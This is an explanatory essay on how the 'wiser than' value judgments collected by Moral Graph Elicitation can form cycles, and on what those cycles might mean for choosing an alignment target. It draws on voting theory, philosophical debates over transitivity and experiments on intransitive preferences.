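# Aggregating "wiser than" judgments about values when the comparisons form cycles

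## What a "wiser than" judgment is and where cycles come in

To train a language model to behave well, developers need an *alignment target*, a data structure that describes good behaviour and that they can turn into a training objective. The most familiar targets are based on comparisons or written principles. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people (usually paid labelers) compare a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model toward the ones they rate higher. In constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles and has a model judge outputs against it. A smaller body of work asks the public which values a model should act on. People give different answers, so researchers also need a method for combining them.

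Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed combining people's answers about values by wisdom rather than by popularity. Their participants read about someone who moved from one value to another in a particular situation, and said whether that person had become wiser. Each answer is a "wiser than" judgment. Enough of these judgments, over enough pairs of values, form a network with arrows pointing to the values judged wiser. The hope is that following the arrows leads to the wisest values anyone has put forward. Sometimes the arrows form a cycle instead: most people think A improves on B, most think B improves on C, and most think C improves on A. The judgments in a cycle don't identify a wisest value, so a developer who wants one value to train on has to decide what the cycle means and whether to use anything from it.

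### What "wiser" means here

Klingefjord and colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, had two objections to an ordinary vote on values. First, people live in different circumstances, and a vote discards the information about which value suits which circumstance. Second, people revise their values as they learn, and a vote or an average would settle on the values that the middle of the population holds now rather than those of people who have learned more.

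"Value" is used here in a narrow sense taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor: a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that is not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want a place open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Intimacy is a value because the chooser wants to honour it, whereas the opening hours are only a practical concern. A *values card* describes a value as a short list of things a person attends to when choosing. This makes values more specific than the usual one-word labels. "Honesty" becomes several cards, since one person who tries to be honest attends to the limits of the evidence and another to the ways a listener might misread the words.

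Value X is called wiser than value Y for a person in a given context if, having learned to choose by X, the person will "no longer need to choose by" Y in that context. Klingefjord and colleagues give two examples of why this might happen: X may have clarified what was really important about Y, or it may have balanced Y adequately with other important values.

"Wiser than" is a stronger relation than preference. A person can like X better than Y and still need Y, in which case X is not wiser by this definition. In their study, for example, participants answering a question about parenting agreed that a person who moved from instilling discipline in a child to igniting the child's curiosity had gained in wisdom, because both values aim at a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity achieves it more effectively. They found neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment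 better than the other. Moving between those two values would be a "shift in focus", a decision that some other good matters, so there is no arrow between them.

### From an interview to an arrow

The procedure, called Moral Graph Elicitation, begins with a chat. A participant picks a contentious question that a user might put to ChatGPT and says what the model should consider in answering. A GPT-4 chatbot then tries to identify the value behind the participant's opinion. It may ask what good thing a rule exists to protect, when the participant last made a similar choice and what they paid attention to, or whom they admire for the way they make such choices. Ninety-seven percent of participants reached a values card.

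The card can differ greatly from the opening remark, as it did in one transcript. When asked how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion, a participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion was murder. Several questions later, after the participant had described a pregnancy scare in college, the chatbot produced a card titled "Religious Adherence", about helping users keep to their own religious beliefs. The participant objected that this could mean encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in a false religion, and accepted the card for fellow Christians only, but the displayed card doesn't include that restriction. Other participants vote on the card, so anything the interview leaves out of it is lost to the rest of the process.

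The software then checks whether the new card duplicates an existing one. It finds cards with similar content, and a language model judges whether any of them expresses the same value. The main test is whether someone following one card would attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits; otherwise the new card joins the pool. When the researchers later checked these mergers with participants, 95 percent felt that the merged card represented them well. A wrong merger affects every later step because it combines votes about two different values at one point of the graph.

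GPT-4 then groups cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of one another and writes stories about fictional people who move between them. For each story, it works out what both values were really about, what the move clarified, and how each item on the old card looks in light of the new one. Every participant reads three stories, which the software picks because they are close to the participant's own value, and answers yes, no or not sure to whether the person in the story became wiser. Where a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one and label it with the context. The values and the arrows between them form a *moral graph*.

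In *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier account of the same study, Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) describe a stricter test and list four possible answers (a gain in wisdom, a loss, an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure). They drew no arrow where a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or where the answers varied widely.

When the only answers are yes, no and not sure, a "no" may mean either that the person in the story became less wise or that the two values are unrelated. So a majority of noes on a move from Y to X does not show that Y is wiser than X. To learn that, one would have to ask about the move from X to Y or offer "a loss" as a fourth answer, as the four-answer version does.

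It is also not entirely clear what a "yes" measures. The prompts instruct GPT-4 to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the method open to bias from the model, that they do not know how much a convincing story can sway a reader, and that participants may use "wiser" in a different sense from the definition.

In the last step, the researchers picked the winning values for each context with PageRank, an algorithm first devised for ranking web pages. It gives a value a high score when other high-scoring values point to it. If one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, the support A received from B passes on to D, although nobody compared D with B. Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) argue for this in an earlier design post, *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, using an example with three people.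 Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has in effect called Betty a good judge of the matter, so it seems reasonable to count Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too. Edelman and Klingefjord add that this inference is especially fair if the graph has no cycles. If Carla in turn thinks Alice's value is wiser than her own, the same argument passes Alice's support back to Alice's own value.

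### The trial and its one cycle

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure on 500 Americans, recruited to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. They chose three divisive prompts: the question from the Christian girl, a parent's question about how to handle a 10-year-old who refused to do his homework, and a request to describe the weapons that the January 6 rioters used. The median participant took 15 minutes. After removing duplicate values, they had a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows.

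When participants saw their own value next to a neighbour that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89 percent said their value was in a fair position. They were rating a graph and not the behaviour of a model trained on it, since no such model existed yet.

The graph contained one small cycle. The researchers ignored its arrows when they aggregated the rest, and they say their process doesn't specify how to handle cycles. One cycle in so sparse a graph is little evidence of how often people's judgments form cycles. In such cases, they suggest, a developer might train separate, personalised models or fall back on another method such as voting. In the October 2023 account, Edelman and Klingefjord describe a broader policy of making no arrows where people disagree about the direction or where loops would form. They report that disagreement over direction ruled out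 only 2 of the 71 candidate arrows that had enough votes, a count that differs from the later paper's.

This policy rests on a theory of where cycles come from. In their August 2023 design post, Edelman and Klingefjord expected cycles to be rare except on questions of raw power, where one group can win only if another loses. On such questions, people would stop asking what is wise and start protecting their group, so that "Group A's answers will point one way; group B's, the other." A cycle would then be a sign of such a conflict. The post recommends removing the related arrows aggressively, erasing the related votes, and handing the dispute to a mechanism better suited to bargaining. Klingefjord and colleagues gave the same explanation for cycles in 2024. It is a reasonable guess, but they had only one small cycle to test it on, and cycles can also arise for more innocent reasons.

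### What the authors have built since

Their later work has moved toward training models and a wider theory, and their treatment of cycles has changed little. In 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model that marks which parts of its answers draw on which values. It was trained on synthetic conversations rather than votes like those of the 500 Americans. To generate the conversations, the institute used a chain of prompts to reason about each user's situation and pick out what was worth attending to. The institute's *Research Applications* also lists a large synthetic moral graph for fine-tuning an open model among its projects.

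*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, December 2025) argues that AI systems and the institutions around them should both fit what people value, and that neither preference orderings nor free text can represent values well enough for that. An ordering leaves out why someone ranks one thing above another, and a line of text such as "be helpful" has no fixed meaning across situations. The paper calls for "thick models of value", which are explicit structures that constrain what can count as a value and can represent one value as an improvement on another. Its case study is the moral graph, in which it says graph algorithms can find a group's wisest values. It lists as open questions whether the method scales to larger and more diverse populations, and what formal properties and guarantees a democratic mechanism for aggregating values could have. Any such guarantee would have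 to cover graphs with cycles.

The same concern recurs in Klingefjord's *Model Integrity and Character* (February 2026), which praises the new constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude but complains that the constitution has no formal account of how values relate to one another or how to revise them. The moral graph is an attempt at such an account, and its success depends partly on what happens when its arrows conflict.

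### How majorities come to run in a circle

Voting theory has terms for conflicts of this kind. A relation is *transitive* if "A over B" and "B over C" always imply "A over C", as with "taller than". A *cycle* is a chain of comparisons that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. "Beats" in rock, paper, scissors forms a cycle, so it is not transitive. In a *majority comparison*, people choose between two options, and the one with more votes wins. If every pair has exactly one recorded winner, the options and their results form a *tournament*, as in a league where each team plays every other team once and no game ends in a draw. If some pairs have no result, the tournament is *partial*. An option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes is a *Condorcet winner*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

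A tournament without cycles is a ranking, and the option at the top is the Condorcet winner. A tournament with cycles can still have a Condorcet winner if the cycles are further down, but it has none if there is a cycle at the top.

Condorcet's discovery was that this can happen even when every voter is perfectly consistent. Three voters and three options are enough:

| Voter | Wisest | Middle | Least wise |
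|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Third | Z | X | Y |

Each voter's ranking is free of cycles. The first and third voters put X above Y, so X beats Y by two votes to one. The first and second put Y above Z, so Y beats Z by the same margin. But Z also beats X two to one, because the second and third voters put Z above X, whereas a consistent group ranking would put X above Z. Voting theorists call this pattern a *Condorcet cycle*, and it leaves no option as the Condorcet winner. The cycle arises even though none of the voters changed their mind, made a mistake or had to vote for a group interest.

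That complicates reading a cycle as a sign of a power struggle. Suppose two blocs of unequal size vote their interests on every pair of values, and each has a consistent ranking. The larger bloc wins every pair, so the majority relation matches its ranking and has no cycle. Consistent voters can produce a cycle of three only if they hold at least three different rankings, as in the table, or if different people vote on different pairs. In Moral Graph Elicitation, different people vote on different pairs by design, since each participant judges only three stories. If members of one bloc happen to judge X against Y and Y against Z, and members of the other judge Z against X, the arrows can form a cycle even though each bloc's ranking is consistent.

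### A running example

The table below shows invented data on four values, A, B, C and D, in a single context. Twenty people judged each of the six pairs, for a total of 120 judgments. To keep the arithmetic simple, every judgment is that one value in the pair is wiser than the other, with no "not sure" answers and no unrelated values.

| Pair | Wiser by majority | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
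| A and B | A | 14–6 | 8 |
| B and C | B | 12–8 | 4 |
| C and A | C | 11–9 | 2 |
| A and D | A | 11–9 | 2 |
| B and D | B | 19–1 | 18 |
| C and D | C | 14–6 | 8 |

Every pair has a winner, so this is a complete tournament. D loses to the other three. Among those three, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Every value loses at least once, so there is no Condorcet winner. On a moral graph, where arrows point toward the wiser value, the cycle would run from B to A, from A to C, and from C back to B.

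Counting victories does not pick a winner, because A, B and C each win two comparisons and lose one. The sizes of the majorities differ, but they give reasons to favour different values. C's win over A, by 11 to 9, is the narrowest in the cycle. If two of those 20 people had answered the other way, A would beat every other value. But A only just beats D, which B defeats by 19 to 1. There are therefore grounds to favour A if head-to-head results matter most, and B if the overall weight of support does. Which value a model ends up with depends on the rule chosen for adding up the votes, and on whether C's 11–9 win reflects a real division of opinion or the luck of which 20 people answered.

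Unlike the table, real data would have gaps. A set of 85 values has 3,570 possible pairs, and the trial's 100 arrows can join fewer than 3 percent of them. The participants gave little reason to discount pairs of values that came from different prompts. When the software showed them related cards, they picked cards from other prompts as wise for their own prompt about as often as cards from the same prompt (38.3 against 38.2 percent of the time). Votes were also scarce. Five hundred people who judge three stories each produce at most 1,500 judgments, an average of at most 15 per arrow. With so few comparisons, a cycle can go unnoticed because nobody made the comparison that would close it, and a value can top the ranking because nobody compared it with a better one.

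The table also rests on the assumption that the 120 answers are sincere. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the interview makes it hard to pass off a slogan as a value, but they limit the claim to well-meaning participants and leave malicious ones to later work. Once the values cards exist, a strategic participant can distort the result without fooling the chatbot, by answering the stories dishonestly. In the example, two false answers on C against A could turn a cycle into a clear win for A.

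## Deciding whether "wiser than" has to be transitive

In the running example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If "wiser than" has to be transitive, at least one of these results is wrong, and the developer has to find it. Otherwise all three may be right, in which case deleting one to break the cycle would discard a correct result. Philosophers have long argued over whether "better than" has to be transitive. Most of their arguments also apply to "wiser than", though some only partly.

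### The argument from meaning

The shortest argument for transitivity appeals to the grammar of comparatives. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, holds that "better than" is transitive as "a fact of logic", because for any property F the relation "Fer than" is necessarily transitive. If "better" works like "taller", anyone who says that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A has either misjudged one of the pairs or misused the word.

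Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, doubts that the meaning of "better" can settle whether "better than" is transitive. He grants that people picture value as a line, with better things further to the right, and that this picture may have become part of what "better" means. But people once pictured time as a single line too, with every event at its own place, and physicists gave that picture up after Einstein. Rachels thinks transitivity is a generalisation from the many cases in which it holds, and that a good enough counterexample would overturn it.

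"Wiser" is the comparative of "wise", so Broome's principle covers the ordinary word. It less clearly covers the arrows of a moral graph, because the judgments are about a *person* becoming wiser, while the arrows join *values*. Someone might give up deference to teachers for independence, then independence for attention to results, and finally return to deference with a better sense of why it matters. This person may be wiser after every step, as transitivity requires, even though the arrows between the three values form a cycle. A more detailed values card might distinguish the early deference from the later one, but only if the person now attends to different things.

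### Money pumps

Another argument concerns the consequences of acting on cyclical preferences, rather than the meaning of words. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with a new professor and a corrupt dean. The professor has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (A). The dean could also arrange an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank means only slightly lower pay, but prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. This is the same cycle as in the running example. The professor pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor now holds the original contract, is $60 poorer, and would pay to make the same swaps again.

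The usual reply is that a professor with foresight would stop before paying. Suppose the dean charges only for the last swap, from B to A, leaving the professor with A−, which is contract A less a small payment. If the payment is small enough, A− is still better than B, so the professor would accept that swap. Swapping C for B therefore leads to A−, which is worse than C. So the professor takes C, stops there, and pays nothing.

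Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version, and puts the offers in a different order:

1. The dean offers to stop at once if the professor pays a little to keep A, which leaves the professor with A−.
2. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B and then stop.
3. If the professor refuses again, the dean offers to swap A for C.

The professor reasons backwards from the third offer, where they would take C. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first a choice between A− and B. Foresight now leads them to pay for A−, even though they could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

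There are two well-known replies to this argument. The first is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that "A− when I could have had A for free" counts as worse than plain A−. Gustafsson answers that if there were no limit on such descriptions, no sequence of choices could be irrational. He would treat two outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference, and he thinks a lost chance to keep A is a sunk cost. The second reply is *resolute choice*, which means adopting a plan to refuse every offer and keeping to it. But at the third offer the professor prefers C to A, so keeping to the plan means choosing against that preference. If adopting the plan changes the preference, the professor avoids the loss by giving up the cyclic preferences, which is what the argument recommended.

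Rachels responds differently, by separating what is better from what a rational person prefers when all three options are available. Such a person may keep one option while knowing that another is better, and so never pays. The drawback is that, on this view, it can be rational to turn down an improvement.

All of this concerns one agent whose preferences stay fixed. The majorities in the vote table don't necessarily come from a single agent, because different people may have judged each pair, but a developer who acted on the majorities would be one. Suppose a developer has trained a model on A, then retrains it on C because most people judged C wiser, then on B, and then on A again. The developer has used three training runs to get back to the start. That is a good reason not to act on the majority judgments one at a time, but it doesn't show that any of them is false.

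### Spectrum arguments

The best-known case against transitivity uses a series of small steps. Rachels describes nine headaches, each somewhat milder than the one before. The first is an agonising migraine that lasts 5 minutes. The others last 10, 20, 40 and 90 minutes, then 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours. The day-long headache is only slightly worse at every moment than being unconscious.

Ten minutes of a pounding migraine seems worse than five minutes of a slightly stronger one, and the same goes for each of the eight steps between neighbouring headaches. At each step the pain lasts about twice as long but eases only somewhat. If "worse than" is transitive, the mild day-long headache must then be worse than the five minutes of agony. Rachels denies that the mild headache is worse, and most of the migraine sufferers he asked would choose it. To keep other reasons out of the comparison, he stipulates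 that a person with a shorter headache is unconscious for the rest of the day, and that dread of the pain plays no part.

This breaks transitivity without producing a cycle. A cycle requires the five minutes of agony to be *worse* than the mild day, not merely no better. Rachels accepts that stronger claim for some cases.

Rachels explains this by saying that different factors decide different comparisons. Neighbouring headaches are about equally intense, so duration decides. The headaches at the two ends of the series differ so much in intensity that intensity outweighs duration. Larry Temkin, who developed the argument alongside Rachels, calls a principle "essentially comparative" if the factors that matter in comparing two alternatives may vary with the alternatives (quoted in Dancy, *Essentially Comparative Concepts*). In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin gives the example of fifty people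 with a severe psychosis, which many would judge worse than almost any number of people with a slight cold. He concludes, more cautiously than Rachels, that people who let quality override quantity in this way may have to give up transitivity.

Many critics accept that people's intuitions follow this pattern but distrust the intuitions, partly because some examples involve very large numbers. Rachels has a second example in which 26 lives run from a year of agony to 10<sup>50</sup> years of very mild pain, and nobody can picture 10<sup>50</sup> years. He sets out the objection himself. Suppose that a million years of mild pain is worse than three seconds of agony, and that a long pain is as bad as its parts added together. A year contains about ten million three-second spells, so 10<sup>13</sup> years of mild pain would be worse than a year of agony, and 10<sup>50</sup> years far worse still.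 (Rachels gives 10<sup>16</sup>, an arithmetic slip that does not affect the argument.) He rejects the supposition about three seconds of agony, though he admits that he finds it too hard to decide by intuition. He considers the headaches the better example, since everyone knows how long a day is.

Voorhoeve's objection in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* also applies to the headaches. People often use a shortcut called similarity-based decision-making, in which they ignore a respect in which two options look alike and decide on another. Neighbouring headaches look alike in intensity, so people decide by duration. This is close to Temkin's own description of what people do, but he and Voorhoeve disagree about whether they are right to do it. Temkin thinks a change of factor can be the correct response to a new pair, while Voorhoeve thinks it can be a habit that discards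 a small but real difference in intensity, and eight such differences separate agony from a mild ache.

Hanson, in *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, adds that our moral perception is too blurred for us to tell a real failure of transitivity from one caused by errors, and he would keep assuming transitivity. Experiments on people's choices can test his prediction that mostly transitive preferences plus error would explain the cycles if people ranked random triples of options and estimated their own chance of a mistake.

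The critics seem to have the stronger case about very long chains, but the headache example is harder to dismiss. On either view, the practical lesson for a moral graph is much the same. A chain of small, confident comparisons can lead to a conclusion that a direct comparison would reject. Rachels says that anyone who gives up transitivity must compare A with C directly instead of inferring the result. A cautious developer could likewise directly compare the two ends of any long chain of arrows.

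### Whether local gains add up

Klingefjord and colleagues took their idea of how values fit together from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. In Taylor's account, a practical argument starts from what the other person already cares about and tries to show that they have made an error by their own standards, perhaps because they are confused or unwilling to face something. It doesn't need premises that would convince everyone. In one of his examples, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her and assumes that love rules out resentment. Once he sees that a person can feel both, he is sure that he loves her. He trusts this later opinion because he reached it by clearing up a confusion. He has no independent scale of self-knowledge on which to compare it with the earlier one.

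This justifies each transition locally, by comparing a view with the one it replaced. On a strict reading, the local gains add up to an order. Suppose a fixed set of things matters in a given context, and write H(X) for the ones that value X honours. Let X be wiser than Y only when X honours everything in the set that Y does and something more, so that H(Y) is a proper subset of H(X). This relation is transitive, and a cycle is impossible because H(X) would have to be a proper subset of itself. The relation is a *partial order*, which is transitive but can leave some pairs unranked. Here most pairs would have no arrow, since each value would honour something that the other misses.

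The definition that Klingefjord and colleagues use comes close to this. If a person who has learned to choose by X no longer needs Y, then X should have lost nothing important in Y. But someone reading a story about the move from Y to X may notice what was gained and miss what was lost. Suppose there are three values for advising a friend. The first attends to honesty and kindness, the second to honesty and independence, and the third to kindness and independence. Moving from the first to the second corrects a neglect of independence, moving to the third corrects a neglect of kindness, and moving back to the first corrects a neglect of honesty. Each move also drops something the previous value attended to, so none counts as a gain in wisdom under the definition. A reader who notices only the corrections will still judge all three moves to be gains, and those judgments form a cycle.

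The definition itself is also loose, because it allows X to be wiser than Y if X balances Y *adequately* with other values, and an adequate balance can leave a little out. Over several steps, those small losses may add up to a large one, much as eight modest reductions in pain turn a migraine into a mild ache. Someone at the end of the chain could then reasonably see returning to the first value as a gain.

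Whether a move is a gain may also depend on who makes it. Taylor's arguments address a particular person with a particular confusion, and the definition likewise refers to what a person needs. The move from Y to X may help people who held Y because of one misunderstanding, while the move from X to W helps people who held X because of another. Someone who came to X from Y may never have had the second misunderstanding. Both arrows are then sound, but they don't establish that anyone would gain by going from Y to W. So "wiser than" is transitive if one fixes the person, the context and a strict standard for what counts as a gain, but people may vote without holding all three fixed.

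### Values on a par

Some pairs of values may have no order. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange but is not indifferent between them. The usual test of whether two options are equal is to improve one slightly. If the apple and the orange were equal, a slightly better apple would beat the orange. Often it doesn't, which means the two were not equal.

Chang's proposal is that such options are *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and a marginally more creative Mozart would still not outrank Michelangelo. But she does not think that they are beyond comparison. A very bad painter is plainly less creative than Mozart, and one can get from the bad painter to Michelangelo through a series of small improvements. Chang finds it implausible that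 any one of these would turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. (Her argument relies on a chain of small steps, so a reader who distrusts spectrum arguments may want to be careful with this one as well.)

Broome (2021), in *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, argues instead that "better than" is vague in these cases, just as "redder than" is vague for two colours when neither seems redder and they do not seem equally red. Gustafsson thinks that a fully rational person would have no gaps in their preferences, and he constructs a money pump against people who have them, though it is more elaborate and needs more assumptions than the pump against cycles. The dispute between Chang and Broome makes little difference to a survey, because on both accounts there may be no definite fact about which value is wiser, and respondents who are required to choose will still pick one.

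Those forced choices can produce a cycle. The fruit eater may swap the apple for an orange, since they don't rank the apple higher. They may then swap the orange for a slightly bruised apple for the same reason. But they prefer the sound apple to the bruised one. The record then shows the sound apple over the bruised apple, the bruised apple over the orange, and the orange over the sound apple. The eater can produce this cycle without misjudging anything, because two of the three entries are free choices between options on a par that were recorded as rankings.

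Such cycles can be common. If three values are on a par and each forced comparison is equally likely to go either way, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, a chance of 1 in 4. With four values there are six pairs and 64 possible sets of results. Of these, 24 match a ranking, so the chance of at least one cycle is 40 in 64, or 62.5 percent.

Participants in the running example have to pick one value in each comparison, so their 11–9 vote for C over A could be a split between two values on a par. The four-answer version of the American trial comes closer to letting participants report parity.

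### A change of context or criterion

Gustafsson also discusses a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The apparent cycle disappears once the traveller explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, because "staying at home" then covers two options. The traveller ranks staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward, and this ranking is transitive.

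A moral graph can hide a change of this kind, because arrows can share a context label even when each pair of values has its own story. Suppose three stories are all labeled "a child refuses to do homework". In one, the child is exhausted, and readers judge patience wiser than firmness. In another, the child is testing the rules, and they judge firmness wiser than stirring the child's curiosity. In the third, the child is bored, and they judge stirring curiosity wiser than patience. Each judgment may be right in its own story, and the cycle comes from putting all three under one label.

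The criterion can also change while the situation stays the same. The professor went by rank when the salaries were close and by salary when they were far apart. Participants might likewise judge one pair of values by what is honest and another by what the child needs. This is not necessarily careless. Temkin points out that people think many important principles are relevant to some comparisons but not to others.

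This diagnosis is risky because a developer who may split contexts at will can explain away every cycle, just as someone who may redescribe outcomes at will can escape every money pump. Gustafsson's restriction on outcomes suggests a similar one for contexts, under which two contexts count as different only if the difference gives someone a reason to choose differently. The child's exhaustion gives such a reason, but the wording of a story does not.

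### Four readings of a cycle

A cycle in the votes may therefore come from a mistake, a case of parity, a hidden change of context or criterion, or a real conflict between people. Several of these can be present at once, and a developer can rarely tell them apart from the vote totals alone. The developer could find out more by asking the same people about all three pairs, using one story throughout, and offering "neither is wiser" as an answer. If a single careful person's judgments still formed a cycle, Rachels's view would become more attractive. He suggests that where no option in a cycle is best and nothing else favours one of them, all are equally wise choices, so the developer could treat them much like values on a par.

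| Reading | What has happened | What would support it | What it implies for aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | An order exists, and at least one majority has it wrong. | The cycle disappears with more votes or more careful answers. | Collect more judgments on the pairs in the cycle, then fit the order that best explains the votes. |
| Parity | Some of the values have no order, and the question forced one. | Many people choose "neither is wiser" when they can. | Drop the forced arrows and keep any that reflect a real gain. Do not invent a single winner. |
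| Hidden change of context or criterion | Each judgment is right on its own terms, but the terms differ. | The cycle disappears when every comparison uses the same story and standard. | Split the context, or state the criterion, and aggregate each part separately. |
| Real conflict | People hold different orders, each of them consistent. | Individuals are consistent across all the pairs, and the cycle remains with more votes. | More votes will not produce a shared order. Choose a rule for settling the disagreement fairly, or keep more than one value. |

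## How often people's comparisons form cycles

In the studies that most resemble a values survey, people's answers formed cycles on 4 to 8 percent of triples. Answering by coin toss would produce cycles on 25 percent of triples on average, so a rate well below that is a sign of some order. When researchers asked the same people the same questions many times, they found few with stable circular preferences. Most of this work concerns gambles, prizes and motives. There is less evidence on moral judgments, and little of it comes from asking anything close to which of two values is wiser.

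### Experiments designed to produce cycles

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory misdescribes many people's preferences, because a utility scale requires transitivity and people's choices can form cycles. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. X is ahead of Y on intelligence and wealth, Y is ahead of Z on intelligence and looks, and Z is ahead of X on looks and wealth, so anyone who always picks the partner with two advantages out of three will form a cycle. Seventeen students' choices formed this cycle, and none formed the reverse cycle. The majority choices also formed this cycle, with X beating Y by 39 votes to 23, Y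 beating Z by 57 to 5, and Z beating X by 33 to 29.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce persistent cycles. He started from a rule that an employer might follow. The employer cares most about intelligence but, because test scores are unreliable, counts one candidate as more intelligent than another only if their IQs differ by more than 3 points. Otherwise, the employer chooses the more experienced candidate. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and those with lower IQs have more experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of experience, but prefers the third to the first because of intelligence.

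For his first experiment, Tversky designed five gambles that ran from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. The cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. He expected some people to choose by prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and by probability when comparing the first and last.

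Eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates did this in a preliminary session, and Tversky invited only those eight back. Over five weekly sessions, they made each of the ten possible comparisons 20 times. One student chose the first gamble over the second, the second over the third, the third over the fourth and the fourth over the fifth on 75 to 85 percent of trials, but chose the first over the fifth on only 15 percent. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and by his statistical test, chance could not plausibly explain the cycles of five.

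Tversky's second experiment is closer to a judgment about values. He asked 36 undergraduates which of two college applicants they would admit, given percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen went by ability when the gap in ability was large and by the other scores when it was small. Tversky built new sets of applicants around the point at which these 15 seemed to switch, and 31 percent of the triples in their choices were circular. His best-fitting transitive model predicted 20 percent. None of the students had noticed the cycles. One of them, shown the record, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but thought the rule behind the cycles was a reasonable way to choose.

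Neither experiment measures how common cycles are, since Tversky screened his participants and designed the options to produce cycles. He said he was asking whether reliable cycles could be produced, not whether people are generally transitive. He also tested 36 other students without screening, in a single session. Thirteen of them showed the circular pattern with the original gambles. The number fell to six when he widened the gaps in probability, and to eight when he narrowed the gaps between prizes. The spacing of the options therefore matters a good deal, and a count of cycles from one set may not carry over to another.

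Tversky also proved a general result about people who compare options one attribute at a time. Suppose someone takes the difference between x and y on each attribute i, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage with a function φᵢ, and adds up the results. This person prefers x to y when

φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) > 0,

where uᵢ is the person's subjective scale for attribute i. With three or more attributes, such preferences are sure to be transitive only if every φᵢ is a straight line, so that a difference twice as large always counts exactly twice as much. A person who shrugs off small differences, or is especially struck by large ones, will have a cycle somewhere among the possible options. The employer's rule is an extreme case, because differences below the threshold count for nothing.

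Someone who gives each option an overall score before comparing them cannot form a cycle, however oddly they compute the score. Tversky expected people to score whole options when they see them one at a time, and to compare attribute by attribute when the attributes are presented in turn. In a political campaign, speeches by each candidate would encourage voters to score whole candidates, while a debate organised by issue would encourage them to compare candidates issue by issue. Moral Graph Elicitation is more like the debate, because its stories focus on what a move clarified, which encourages participants to look at what changed and pass over what stayed roughly the same.

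### Circular preferences or changing ones

Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that majorities of one person's choices can form a cycle for the same reason that majorities of a group's votes can. They imagine a dissertation adviser who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to the room where she has been teaching. On Mondays the order from nearest to farthest is A, B, C. On Wednesdays it is B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over a term, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These majorities form a cycle, as they do with Condorcet's three voters, even though she follows a consistent order on each weekday.

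Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test instead whether a person always answers from some transitive ranking, though not necessarily the same one each time. At most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true in any ranking, so the percentages of the time that the person makes those three choices cannot add up to more than 200. The adviser's percentages add up to exactly 200. A second adviser in their example picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time and C over A 30 percent of the time. No mixture of rankings could produce these percentages, because they add up to 210, even though this adviser's majority choices put A above B above C with no cycle. With five or fewer options, the hypothesis implies only limits of this kind.

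By this standard, little evidence for circular preferences remains. Tversky had selected his eight students because they seemed prone to cycles, and six of them exceeded the limits, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used updated versions of Tversky's gambles, a set in which every gamble had the same expected value, and a set with prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. Each student made every comparison 20 times, for 818 choices including distractors. One student exceeded the limits significantly with both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did with the other prizes. The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting 77 percent of the students the researchers simulated with choice probabilities that broke the limits.

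They also examined 107 sets of choices, including May's, that earlier researchers had pooled across people. Twelve broke the limits, but only four did so significantly, about as many as one would expect from false alarms alone. They put less weight on this result because some studies let people revisit earlier answers or did nothing to make the answers independent.

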